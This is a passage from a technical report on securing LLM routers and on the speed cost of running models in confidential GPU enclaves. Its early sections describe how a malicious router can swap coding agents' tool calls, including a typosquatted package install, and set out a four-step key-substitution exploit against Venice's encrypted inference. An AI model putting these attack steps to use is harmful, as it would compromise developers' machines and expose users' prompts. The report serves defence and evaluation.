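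Honest operators can lose control of their routers too. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reported that this code had access to every request and response on affected systems. In August, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a separate flaw that let any user make a LiteLLM server send its provider keys to a machine of the user's choice.

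### Why a changed tool call is worse than changed text

A reader can doubt a false answer or check it elsewhere, but a coding agent may run a tool call before anyone reads it.

The change can also be tiny. Suppose the model asks to install the Python package "requests", and the router changes the name to "reqeusts", a package the attacker has registered. The command is still valid and uses the normal package registry, so a filter that checks only web domains lets it through. The agent never receives the original command, so it can't compare the two. The malicious package can stay on the developer's machine and affect later sessions.

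Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would stop such changes. They recorded normal runs on three real software bugs, then replayed them, altering one answer in each run. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls that would run harmful code, introduce bugs, steal private data or install malicious packages. They tried each call on all three bugs, at four levels of subtlety. The last two columns of the table show how often two extra defences stopped the calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

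| Level | What the router does | Stopped by a list of approved domains and packages | Stopped by a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replaces the whole answer with the malicious call | 35% | 50–64% |
| 2 | Adds the call to the real answer | 44% | 40–51% |
| 3 | Adds the call and rewrites the explanation to match | 31% | 42–52% |
| 4 | Regenerates the answer so that the call fits in naturally | 31% | 39–51% |

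Without the extra defences, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode stopped none of the calls at any level. Some more cautious settings didn't help. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to limit the agent to reading files, but it does this by instructing the model, and the router changes the model's answer afterwards. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but they send that request through the same router. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so the result doesn't apply to developers who read every command.

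A developer might not notice the attack from the agent's work, because injecting a call lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

The reviewing model did better than the list of approved domains and packages in most cases, but only because the researchers contacted it without going through the router. Both defences also disrupted normal work, since between 9% and 53% of the calls they stopped were harmless, depending on the level and the reviewer.

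Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar list, which blocked every malicious command in their main test. This is probably because their attacks used unapproved domains or packages, whereas 123 of Fu and colleagues' 400 calls wrote or edited files, which such a list can't judge. But the list failed every time when Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could, for example, host the malicious code on an approved domain.

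Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their tool calls so that clients can detect changes. They found no major provider that did this. Signatures also wouldn't stop a router from reading passwords in the prompt.

### Encrypting past the router

If the model runs in a TEE (arrangement C), the client can encrypt the prompt with the public key in the model server's attestation. The router forwards the ciphertext but cannot read it. The router can still see the customer's account, the requested model, and the size and timing of the messages. It can also delay or drop a request, but the server will reject altered ciphertext.

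Encrypting the prompt also stops the router from converting it to another provider's format or filtering it by content, and the router has to rely on the model server for token counts. If the chosen server fails, the router can't send the same ciphertext to another server unless that server also has the decryption key. As *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) explains, a restarted machine creates a new key, so the client may have to fetch a new attestation and encrypt the prompt again.

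Running the model in a TEE doesn't by itself remove the need to trust the router. Venice AI offers models that run in TEEs operated by NEAR AI and Phala, according to *Is private inference real yet?* In Venice's ordinary TEE mode, prompts still reach its servers unencrypted. Its end-to-end encrypted mode requires the client to encrypt prompts before sending them, according to Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*.

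Developers who copy the guide's sample code would get weaker protection than the name suggests. The code fetches the model's public key from Venice and accepts it if Venice's response marks the attestation as verified, so a dishonest Venice could supply its own key and read the prompts. The guide does advise developers to check Intel's signed report themselves in production.

The sample also encrypts only messages labelled "user" or "system". In a longer conversation, it leaves the model's earlier answers and any tool call results unchanged. A coding agent that used this code could send the contents of source files to Venice unencrypted.

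### The flaw in Venice's encryption

In November 2026, a security researcher known as KTibow reported a problem that checking the attestation wouldn't solve. As Miller explains, the client used the model server's key to encrypt its prompt, but it sent the key for encrypting the answer in a separate, unprotected header. Someone who controlled Venice's servers could exploit this in four steps:

1. The client creates a key pair for the answer and puts the public key in the header.
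2. The attacker replaces that key with their own.
3. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the attacker's key.
4. The attacker reads the answer, encrypts it again with the client's real key and sends it on.

The user receives an encrypted answer that looks normal. The attestation remains valid because the TEE is running exactly the approved code.

The attacker could get the prompt too. The client encrypts each message separately, and anyone can encrypt a new message with the model server's public key. KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could add a message telling the model to repeat everything before it. If the attacker also replaced the key used to encrypt the model's reply, they could read the conversation in that reply.

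NEAR AI designed this message format, and Phala kept it as an older option. According to Miller, volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the flaw, and one of those reviews was Miller's own. Venice's guide still described the separate header on 25 November, the day KTibow posted about the problem.

To prevent this attack, the client has to protect the prompt together with everything that affects the answer or determines who can read it. It can put the full conversation, the settings and the key for encrypting the answer in one encrypted message. To change the key, an attacker would then have to replace the whole message, and couldn't include the user's prompt without knowing it.

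The router still needs to read some information, such as the model's name. The client can include a second copy of this information inside the encrypted message, and the TEE can refuse the request if the two copies differ. AES-GCM can also authenticate data it doesn't encrypt, so the TEE would detect any change to the readable information.

TLS also avoids the problem, because the client and server derive the keys for both directions from the same exchange. The client therefore never sends a separate key for encrypting the answer, which an attacker could replace.

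### Running the router in a TEE

Most providers don't run their models in TEEs, so they can't give a client an attested key for encrypting its prompt. Arrangement B protects the prompt only as far as the router, which decrypts it inside a TEE.

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS in this way. A small program on the client's machine checks the router's attestation and sends the prompt only if the check succeeds. The operator's untrusted software chooses the provider account and supplies its key, but the attested code contains the list of permitted destinations, so the operator can't redirect the prompt to its own server. The attested code passes the prompt and answer on unchanged and gives the operator only the token counts, status and timing.

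AEGIS uses the encrypted session to protect each piece of an answer as it arrives, instead of signing each answer. An agent can therefore start on a tool call before the answer is complete without risking that the router has changed it. The operator signs a description of each software release, including its source code and measurement, and publishes it in an append-only log.

Xie and colleagues tested the four attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined:

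- changing a command
- swapping a package name
- injecting a command only under chosen conditions
- searching the traffic for secrets

All four worked on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them. These tests assume that the TEE hardware is secure.

The researchers also tested whether Codex and Claude Code could find faults in the small program inside the TEE. They planted ten violations of its security rules, of which Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the planted faults were isolated, and someone trying to hide a backdoor would probably make it harder to spot.

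AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same routing code took 3.7 milliseconds outside a TEE, so the protection added about 2 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The total delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB one, because the system had to encrypt and copy more data. In tests with real providers, a complete request typically took about a second.

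### Recording the route

In AEGIS, the operator still chooses among the approved providers and accounts. Wang and Tian give the client more control through a machine-readable contract. The contract states which providers and models may receive the request first, when the router may try another, how many attempts it may make and what prices apply. The protected router uses only routes that both this contract and the operator's own policy allow.

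Suppose the contract says to start with provider A and use provider B only if A times out.

| What happened | Does the client accept it? |
|---|---|
| A answered | Yes |
| A timed out, then B answered | Yes |
| B answered without an attempt at A | No |
| A rejected the request permanently, then B answered | No |
| A timed out, then the right model answered from an unapproved address | No |

When the answer ends, the code in the TEE signs a record of every attempt, including failures. The record also contains hashes of the request, contract and answer, along with the provider's token counts and the expected charge:

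charge = [input price × (input tokens − cached tokens) + cached price × cached tokens + output price × output tokens] / 1,000,000

Prices are per million tokens, and cached tokens are parts of the prompt that the provider has already processed. A request with 40,000 input tokens, 30,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.115 if the prices are $5 for uncached input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The client can repeat this calculation and compare the result with the bill.

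In Wang and Tian's tests, the client rejected records from which they had removed a failed first attempt. It also rejected records with a changed provider, model or charge, and answers with missing, repeated or reordered pieces.

Because the records pass through the operator's systems, the operator can use the hash of a request to confirm a guess about the prompt. If it suspects that a customer sent one of ten standard forms, for instance, it may be able to hash each one and see which matches. The operator can also withhold a record, which would leave the client with an authentic answer, or the beginning of one, but no way to confirm the route or the charge.

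When each system handled one request at a time, this design's 95th-percentile latency was 0.442 milliseconds higher than an ordinary router's. Its peak throughput was 21% lower. Wang and Tian took these measurements on an Apple computer without a TEE, so they don't show that the design is faster than AEGIS. They also ran 30 successful requests through an Amazon TEE, but none of those used a fallback provider.

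### What the provider can still do

The provider can still read the prompt with either protected router. Neither router would have prevented the thefts reported in The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), because the attackers took the prompts from the providers.

The provider can still substitute a cheaper model, or report 3,000 output tokens for an answer that contained 2,000. Wang and Tian's router would then calculate the charge correctly from the false count and sign the result.

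Sometimes the next company is another router and doesn't run the model itself. Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS with OpenRouter as one of its destinations. The first router there can't read the prompt outside its TEE, but OpenRouter decrypts it and passes it to another company, so users have to trust OpenRouter and whichever provider it chooses.

Xie and colleagues suggest that AEGIS could require an attestation from the next router before forwarding a prompt. If every router and the model server ran in TEEs, AEGIS could forward the encrypted prompt without decrypting it. Their prototype doesn't do this yet, and the approach would work only with providers that offer attested machines.

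## How much slower is protected inference, and why?

Running a model in a TEE reduces the number of tokens per second a provider gets from the same GPUs. Most published measurements put the loss between about zero and 40%, and a few are higher. Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic or its access to its own memory. The extra time is spent moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, and moving data between GPUs, so the loss depends on how often a particular model and server do this.

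Most benchmarks measure throughput, the number of tokens per second a server produces for all its users. The server groups requests into a batch, and each decode step produces one token for every request in the batch. Individual users notice the time to the first token and the time between later tokens.

Authors also calculate the loss in different ways, and may call any of the results "overhead". If confidential mode cuts throughput from 100 to 75 tokens per second, some authors report the 25% drop in throughput. Others report the 33% increase in time per token, which is also the increase in GPUs the provider needs to serve the same traffic.

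### Results on Hopper GPUs

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that typical requests lost less than 7% of their speed. Zhu and Yin work for Phala, which sells protected inference. The team used vLLM, an open-source model server, and sent it one request at a time.

| Model | Throughput lost on an H100 | Throughput lost on an H200 |
|---|---|---|
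| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | None | 2.3% |

The percentage slowdown is smaller for larger models because the added time per token hardly changes. On the H100, confidential mode added about 0.6 ms to the 8-billion-weight model's 7.6 ms per token, and about 0.7 ms to the 14-billion-weight model's 14.3 ms.

The result for the 70-billion-weight model is of limited use because, even with protection off, the H100 produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms. An extra millisecond adds only 0.25% to a step that long. A well-tuned server would run the same model many times faster, so the same delay would slow it by a larger percentage.

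*Confidential LLM Inference* reports similar losses for Llama 2 7B on an H100. They ranged from 4.4% to 7.5% and shrank as batches and prompts grew.

Schambach and colleagues got much worse results on an H200 with Llama 3.1 8B. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for small batches and 35.0% for batches of 64, while the time between tokens grew by 73.9% and 35.2%, respectively. The throughput and timing figures are consistent only if they calculated throughput overhead as a percentage of the slower, protected speed. In that case, the H200 lost about 39% of its throughput with small batches and 26% with batches of 64.

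Zhu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same type of GPU and lost only 8.8%. Part of the difference comes from the server software. Schambach and colleagues used TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own model server, with weights stored at 8 bits. This shortens each step, so a fixed delay slows it by a larger percentage. Shorter steps can't explain the whole difference, because the delay was also longer. An H200 needs about 1.7 ms just to read 8 GB of weights from its memory, so a 73.9% slowdown adds at least 1.2 ms per token, compared with about 0.7 ms in Zhu and colleagues' test. Schambach and colleagues ran their later test on a pre-production machine, which may have added to the delay.

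The time to the first token rose less, by 38.3% for a 32-token prompt and 11.2% for a 1,024-token prompt. The increase was smaller for the longer prompt because the GPU had more arithmetic to do for each exchange with the CPU. The extra software that Schambach and colleagues wrote to keep administrators out of the application had no measurable effect on speed. Attesting the CPU and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds.

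### Results on Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on B300 GPUs, with 4 to 256 requests at a time and prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens. Protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss over the 14 tests was 3.9%, although NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance". The tests used patched versions of SGLang, another open-source model server, and of a library that SGLang uses for GPU calculations, so a provider that installs the standard versions may not get the same result.

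Asad and Grunseid tested both kinds of software on B200 GPUs and published their results in August 2026. They ran each test on one physical machine with protection on and off, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of VM. A well-configured server lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and standard software lost 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure, but they also published the poor results and explained how to reproduce them.

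They say protected inference is slower because the CPU spends extra time on every command it sends to the GPU, and because GPUs exchange data more slowly when they encrypt it.

### The cost of each command

One decode step can involve hundreds or thousands of commands. Asad and Grunseid estimate that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each:

added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

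A test of this used a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on one B200, with standard vLLM and a batch of 8. Without protection, the server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 ms. With protection, throughput fell to 1,179 tokens per second and a step took 6.79 ms.

Protected inference made each step about 2.27 ms, or 50%, longer, and throughput fell by 33%. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, so a delay of 12 microseconds per command would add 2.22 ms, which is close to the measured delay.

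Encryption causes only a small part of the delay. The encryption library used 0.5% of the CPU's time during decoding, so most of the delay comes from preparing each exchange.

Larger batches reduce the delay's share of each step, because the GPU does more work for each command. If a larger batch made the unprotected step take 15 ms, the same 2.27 ms delay would lengthen it by 15% and reduce throughput by 13%. At 30 ms, throughput would fall by 7%. Asad and Grunseid expect the delay to fall to about 15% of the step at the batch sizes a busy service uses.

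Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their speed, because they shorten the calculations but not the delay that protection adds. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that in one test, a server lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the faster B300.

**CUDA graphs** reduce the number of commands. The server records a fixed sequence of GPU calculations once, and the CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's small test loop, this cut the time per step from 172.6 to 45.2 microseconds. When one graph covered the whole step, confidential mode slowed the loop by only about 4%.

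Real servers don't reach that figure because they can't always record a whole step as one graph. vLLM splits the step at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), which is why 185 commands remain. Without any graphs, the same server slowed from 246 to 127 tokens per second. That adds about 30 ms per step, which would correspond to roughly 2,500 commands at 12 microseconds each.

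Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance*, also found that turning graphs off made protected decoding much slower. They work for Tinfoil, which runs models in TEEs. Some research tools that inspect a model's internal values can't use graphs, so the full slowdown applies to them.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, can also increase communication between the CPU and GPU, because the server guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together. In Verma and Drean's tests on one Blackwell GPU, turning it on raised the overhead from about 21–26% to as much as 70%. A provider should therefore test whether it still helps in confidential mode.

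### When the GPU has to wait for a copy

At the end of each decode step, the GPU has chosen a token and the CPU needs to read its number, which takes up only a few bytes. A normal server starts copying the number and prepares the next step before the copy finishes, so the GPU can go straight on to the next calculation.

In confidential mode, the copy goes through a bounce buffer, and the CPU's request for it, which normally returns at once, blocks until the copy finishes. Each step then proceeds like this:

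1. The GPU finishes its calculation.
2. The CPU asks for the token and waits.
3. The copy arrives, and the CPU prepares the next step.
4. The GPU, idle since the first stage, starts work again.

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from protected inference with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on standard SGLang. With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and GPU use fell from 74% to 57%. With 16 requests, the throughput loss was 34%, so larger batches didn't reduce it.

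They also tested Nemotron, a 120-billion-weight model whose design prevents SGLang from preparing the next step early. Confidential mode therefore had no overlap to remove, and it slowed the model by only 1.7% to 2.8%. The model's large size also helps keep the slowdown small, but the result supports their explanation that waiting causes most of the 39% loss.

The patch runs the copy in a separate thread, which can wait while the main thread prepares the next step. This cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without protection.

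In another test, with a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, turning protection on changed the patched server's results by less than 1% for up to 32 requests at a time. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median performance loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Fixed delays matter less for a model of that size, so a small model might not do as well.

The patches also replace the GPU timer that confidential mode restricts, and they stop requesting pinned memory, which normally speeds up copies to the GPU but provides no benefit on this system.

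In August, the copying patch was not yet standard in released model servers. Knowing which server a provider uses is also not enough to predict the slowdown. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, measured losses of 1% to 13% with vLLM and 3% to 66% with SGLang. Verma and Drean, who used a patched SGLang, found smaller losses with SGLang than with vLLM. Customers should therefore ask which version a provider runs and whether it includes the patch.

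Protection lowered the GPU's **power use** in the unpatched test from 687 watts to 543, because the GPU spent more time idle. Dividing Asad and Grunseid's power figures by throughput shows that energy per token still rose about 29%, from 0.062 joules to 0.080, although they conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use. The patched server should avoid most of this increase. Confidential mode also reserves 700 MB of GPU memory, which is small compared with the B200's usable 183 GB.

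### Commands or copies?

Researchers disagree about how much of the delay comes from commands. *The Serialized Bridge* attributes the delay to small copies from the CPU to the GPU. In its main test, which used standard vLLM, protection cut the throughput of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. In a profile of the server's work, 1,138 copies accounted for 1,545 of the 1,561 ms of added time. Each took about 1.39 ms instead of 0.03 ms, and vLLM made six of them in every decode step.

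Slower copying accounts for most of the slowdown. Six copies, each taking about 1.36 ms longer, add 8.1 ms of the 8.7 ms increase in time per token. The same tests showed no sign that confidential mode slowed GPU commands.

Verma and Drean did find that protection slowed commands on a B300. Starting a GPU calculation took 26 microseconds with protection and 7.4 without. They saw the biggest increase when they moved from one GPU to the multi-GPU mode, so configuration differences may explain part of the disagreement. Neither group could trace exactly what NVIDIA's driver was doing.

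The blocking copies might also account for part of the 2.27 ms in Asad and Grunseid's example, since they ran standard vLLM too. Their formula would then predict the right total but attribute too much of it to commands. Either way, the advice for server operators is largely the same, which is to send fewer, larger pieces of work and avoid making the main thread wait for a copy.

A provider can also avoid the wait without patching the server, by using a vLLM setting that turns off its attempt to overlap steps. In *The Serialized Bridge*, this raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the loss relative to the normal unprotected server's 4,522. Most of the remaining gap came from giving up the overlap, since an unprotected server with the same setting reached only 4,153.

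Moving the copy to another thread recovered more of the lost speed. With 512 requests at once, the protected server came within 8.3% of the unprotected server's speed. That result comes from one set of tests on borrowed hardware, whereas the simple setting helped with three kinds of workload.

One of those workloads moved saved KV caches to the CPU's memory and later back to the GPU, so the data had to cross the encrypted link. On the B300, this raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off the overlap brought it down to 413 ms, because the large transfer no longer competed with the small copies. Keeping the cache on the GPU avoids the transfer.

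### Traffic between GPUs

Protection adds further overhead when a model is spread across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that Blackwell's NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. They report a 10% loss for combining results across GPUs, but the speeds they list for the most common operation, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, differ by 16%. For a very small message, the delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

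Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption may not be the main reason for that delay. They suspect that the GPU's closed firmware has to do extra work before each exchange.

In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also have to add up their results and share the total themselves. Normally the NVSwitch chips can do this for them, but in confidential mode the switches receive only encrypted data, which they can't add.

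Tensor parallelism is especially sensitive to these costs because the GPUs must combine their results at every layer. They exchange data for every token in the prompt during prefill, but for only one new token per request during decode, when the transfer can happen while the GPUs read weights from memory.

Long prompts can therefore increase the slowdown from protection. Asad and Grunseid tested this with 256-token answers and 32 requests at a time. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-weight model, ran on four B200s, with tensor parallelism splitting its attention layers across pairs of GPUs. A 397-billion-weight Qwen model ran on eight B200s without tensor parallelism, so each GPU handled the attention layers for its own share of the requests.

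| Prompt length | MiniMax, with tensor parallelism | Qwen, without tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs had to exchange more data when the prompt was longer. Without tensor parallelism, a longer prompt gave each GPU more arithmetic to do, so the fixed delays took up a smaller share of the time.

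The two series used different models and different numbers of GPUs, although the paper states that only the arrangement of the GPUs differed. A fair test would run the same model in both arrangements. The opposite trends still fit the paper's explanation, because the GPUs must combine attention results in only one of the series.

Both models are mixtures of experts, so only some of their weights process each token. The server can place different experts on different GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. This also creates traffic between GPUs, but in these tests it slowed inference less than combining the attention results at every layer.

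Answer length had a larger effect. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax on eight B200s with tensor parallelism, the patches and the settings they recommend for real services. They kept the prompt at 1,024 tokens.

| Answer length | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The slow exchange during prefill happens once per request, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens. In the same set-up, a 32,000-token prompt with a 2,048-token answer showed no measurable loss. The previous test showed a 14.5% loss at the same prompt length, but its answers were only 256 tokens long and its server used different settings.

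A coding agent may not benefit from this because it often sends a long prompt and receives a short tool call in return. Its slowdown could therefore be near the high end of the range. However, if the server has kept the KV cache from the previous request, it can skip much of prefill and avoid that slowdown.

Using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model also reduced the loss. With 2,048-token answers, MiniMax's loss fell from about 3% on eight B200s to 1.5% on four. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight, so a provider with eight GPUs could run two copies and serve almost twice as many requests.

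Verma and Drean saw the same pattern, but with much larger losses, when they ran Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM.

| Requests at a time | Throughput lost on four B300s | Throughput lost on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid's patched server had no measurable slowdown on eight GPUs when handling a single request. The Kimi test used a different model and different GPUs, but the gap between the two results is large enough to suggest that software caused most of Kimi's slowdown.

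Training puts even more data on the links. When Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s, protection made each step take 11% to 13% longer at ordinary 16-bit precision. At 8 bits, protection made each step take 24% longer, because the calculations finished sooner but the GPUs still had to exchange as much data.

### Busy servers reach their limit sooner

A small loss of throughput can cause a long wait if it leaves the server unable to keep up. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla showed this on one H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished.

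With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the protected server reached its maximum of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. At the same load, the unprotected server completed 0.97 requests per second and could still go slightly faster. The median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. At 40 and 50 requests, both servers were at capacity, and the wait differed by only 9.7%.

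Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 13%, but a user who tested the service at 32 requests would think it made the service seven times slower to respond.

Wang and colleagues also sent requests at fixed rates and reported that the time to the first token rose by 22% for Mistral 7B and 28% for Qwen. But they sent Mistral 10 requests per second, and the same server never completed more than 1.54 per second in the other test. Requests therefore probably spent most of the measured time in a queue, so the percentages don't describe the delay on a lightly loaded server.

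The opposite mistake is to send too few requests. In *The Serialized Bridge*, a B300 that received 1.19 requests per second lost only 1.1% of its throughput. It was idle much of the time, so it could work more slowly and still finish nearly everything that arrived. That result applies to a provider with spare capacity, but it doesn't show how many users the server could support.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point for a similar server with one H100. They divide the difference in speed by the protected speed, so the percentage equals the extra hardware needed. To serve the same number of tokens, a provider would need 64% more GPUs for the standard SGLang server that lost 39%, and about 3% more for a server that lost 3%.

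### Expected losses

The table collects measured throughput losses for different workloads. A "standard" server doesn't have the patches for confidential mode.

| Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7- and 30-billion-weight models, one H100 | 10–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| 8-billion-weight model, one H200, TensorRT-LLM | 26–39% | Schambach and colleagues |
| 72-billion-weight model, one B200, patched SGLang | 0–2%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
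| 8-billion-weight model, one B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 27-billion-weight model, one B300, standard vLLM, 128 requests | 13–26% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| MiniMax, eight B200s, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same server, 256-token answers | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397-billion-weight model, B300s, patched SGLang | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
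| Kimi K2.6, eight B300s, standard vLLM | 32–57% | Verma and Drean |

The low slowdown figures for Blackwell all come from companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it. They are plausible because several groups found the same bottleneck and similar ways around it. A buyer should still ask for a test with its own prompts.

Asad and Grunseid ran most of their multi-GPU tests only once, with random text, and say the results can vary by about two percentage points. In their main MiniMax test, with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests, single runs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, while two sets of repeated runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%. They did not measure services that run prefill and decode on separate machines and so have to send each KV cache over a network.

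## Which hardware limits remain for large models and large services?

The speed tests in the previous section measured models that were already running, and none used more than eight GPUs. A provider also has to load its models, and a large service may have to move data between many servers. Confidential mode slows both far more than it slows a running model.

### Loading the weights

The weights reach a GPU through the encrypted bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid report that this path carried 3.5 GB/s on B200s with protection and 51.6 GB/s without. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give a protected speed of about 10 GB/s, and they don't explain why the two protected speeds differ.

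Their other measurements suggest possible causes of the gap between 3.5 GB/s and 10 GB/s. Each copy has a fixed set-up time, so small copies are slow. The protected path carried 1.9 GB/s in 64 KB copies, 4.9 GB/s in 256 KB copies and 9.6 GB/s in 64 MB copies, so a test that used copies of 100 to 200 KB might well have measured 3.5 GB/s. Using too many CPU threads also slows copying. One thread reached 10.2 GB/s, but sixteen threads together reached only 5.4 GB/s. The 3.5 GB/s figure also appears among tests on four GPUs, whereas the 10 GB/s results came from tests on one.

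The higher figure is probably the better guide for a well-written loader, because two separate tests produced it. It is also close to the CPU's limit, since one core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s and NVIDIA's software uses only one core at a time for each GPU. Adding threads therefore doesn't help, but loading several GPUs at once does, because each GPU has its own encrypted session.

The 397-billion-weight Qwen model from the previous section takes about 400 GB at 8 bits per weight. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the provider has to split the model across several GPUs. The table shows how long it would take to copy the weights from the VM's memory to the GPUs.

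| How the server loads 400 GB | Unprotected, 51.6 GB/s | Protected, 10 GB/s | Protected, 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs at once, 50 GB each | 1 second | 5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Four GPUs at once, 100 GB each | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 29 seconds |
| One GPU after another | 8 seconds | 40 seconds | 114 seconds |

These times assume that GPUs loading at the same time don't slow each other down. They also exclude the time to read the file from disk, which may be longer. A disk system that delivers 5 GB/s takes 80 seconds to read 400 GB, whether or not the server is protected. The confidential VM also has to decrypt the file.

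A provider that loads one model and runs it for days will hardly notice an extra minute of loading time. The delay matters more after a crash or during a sudden rise in traffic, when users are waiting for a new machine to start.

Slow copying is a bigger problem if the server keeps part of the model in the CPU's memory to use fewer GPUs. If it had to copy 3 GB of weights to the GPU for every decode step, each copy would take about 0.06 seconds without protection and 0.3 seconds at 10 GB/s. At the slower speed, the server could produce at most about three tokens per second for each request. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping all the weights and the KV cache on the GPU.

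### Services that swap models

Some providers offer many models that few people use. Giving each its own GPU would be expensive, so they load a model when requests arrive and remove it afterwards.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this arrangement on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each taking up 16 to 27 GB. The server held one model at a time and queued requests for each model separately. In each 20-minute run, requests arrived at irregular intervals, in bursts, or at a rate that rose and then fell. They also varied how long the server waited to fill a batch before processing it. Each answer was 50 tokens long.

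The unprotected server completed 45% to 70% more requests. Measured the way the previous section measures losses, protection reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. It also made the server miss more deadlines:

| Deadline for each request | Met with protection | Met without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 50% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 70% | 85% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Loading models caused most of the gap. Once a model was on the GPU, both servers processed requests at about the same rate. Removing a model took no more than 0.01 seconds in either mode. Even the unprotected GPU spent less than half its time answering requests, largely because it was waiting for models to load.

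The loss therefore depends on how often the server changes models. Suppose loading a model takes 2 seconds without protection and 10 seconds with it. If the server answers requests for 30 seconds between swaps, it gets 25% more done without protection. If it answers requests for ten minutes between swaps, the difference is about 1%.

The test measures the performance lost to swapping, but a provider might not have needed to swap in this case. The three models total about 60 GB, so their weights would have fitted on the H100 together, with roughly 20 GB left for KV caches and other data. A provider with dozens of models couldn't avoid swapping this way, but it could reduce the loss by grouping requests for the same model, although users would wait longer. In the study, smaller and more frequent batches met the most deadlines.

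### Serving across several machines

A single server with eight B200s can hold a very large model. Its 1,464 GB of usable memory fits a trillion weights at 8 bits each, with about 460 GB left for other data. A provider can serve more users by adding servers that each run a complete copy of the model, because the copies don't need to exchange data while running.

Some large services also run prefill and decode on separate groups of connected machines, each tuned to its task. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends much of its time reading memory. After processing a prompt, the prefill machine has to send the whole KV cache to a decode machine before the answer can continue.

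On an ordinary server, the network card reads the cache directly from the GPU's memory. This technique, GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), avoids copying the data through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it, because the GPU won't let another device read its protected memory. The cache has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the cache and puts it in a bounce buffer.
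2. The driver decrypts it into the VM's private memory.
3. The server program encrypts it for the network, and the network card sends it.
4. The receiving VM decrypts it, then encrypts it again for its own GPU.
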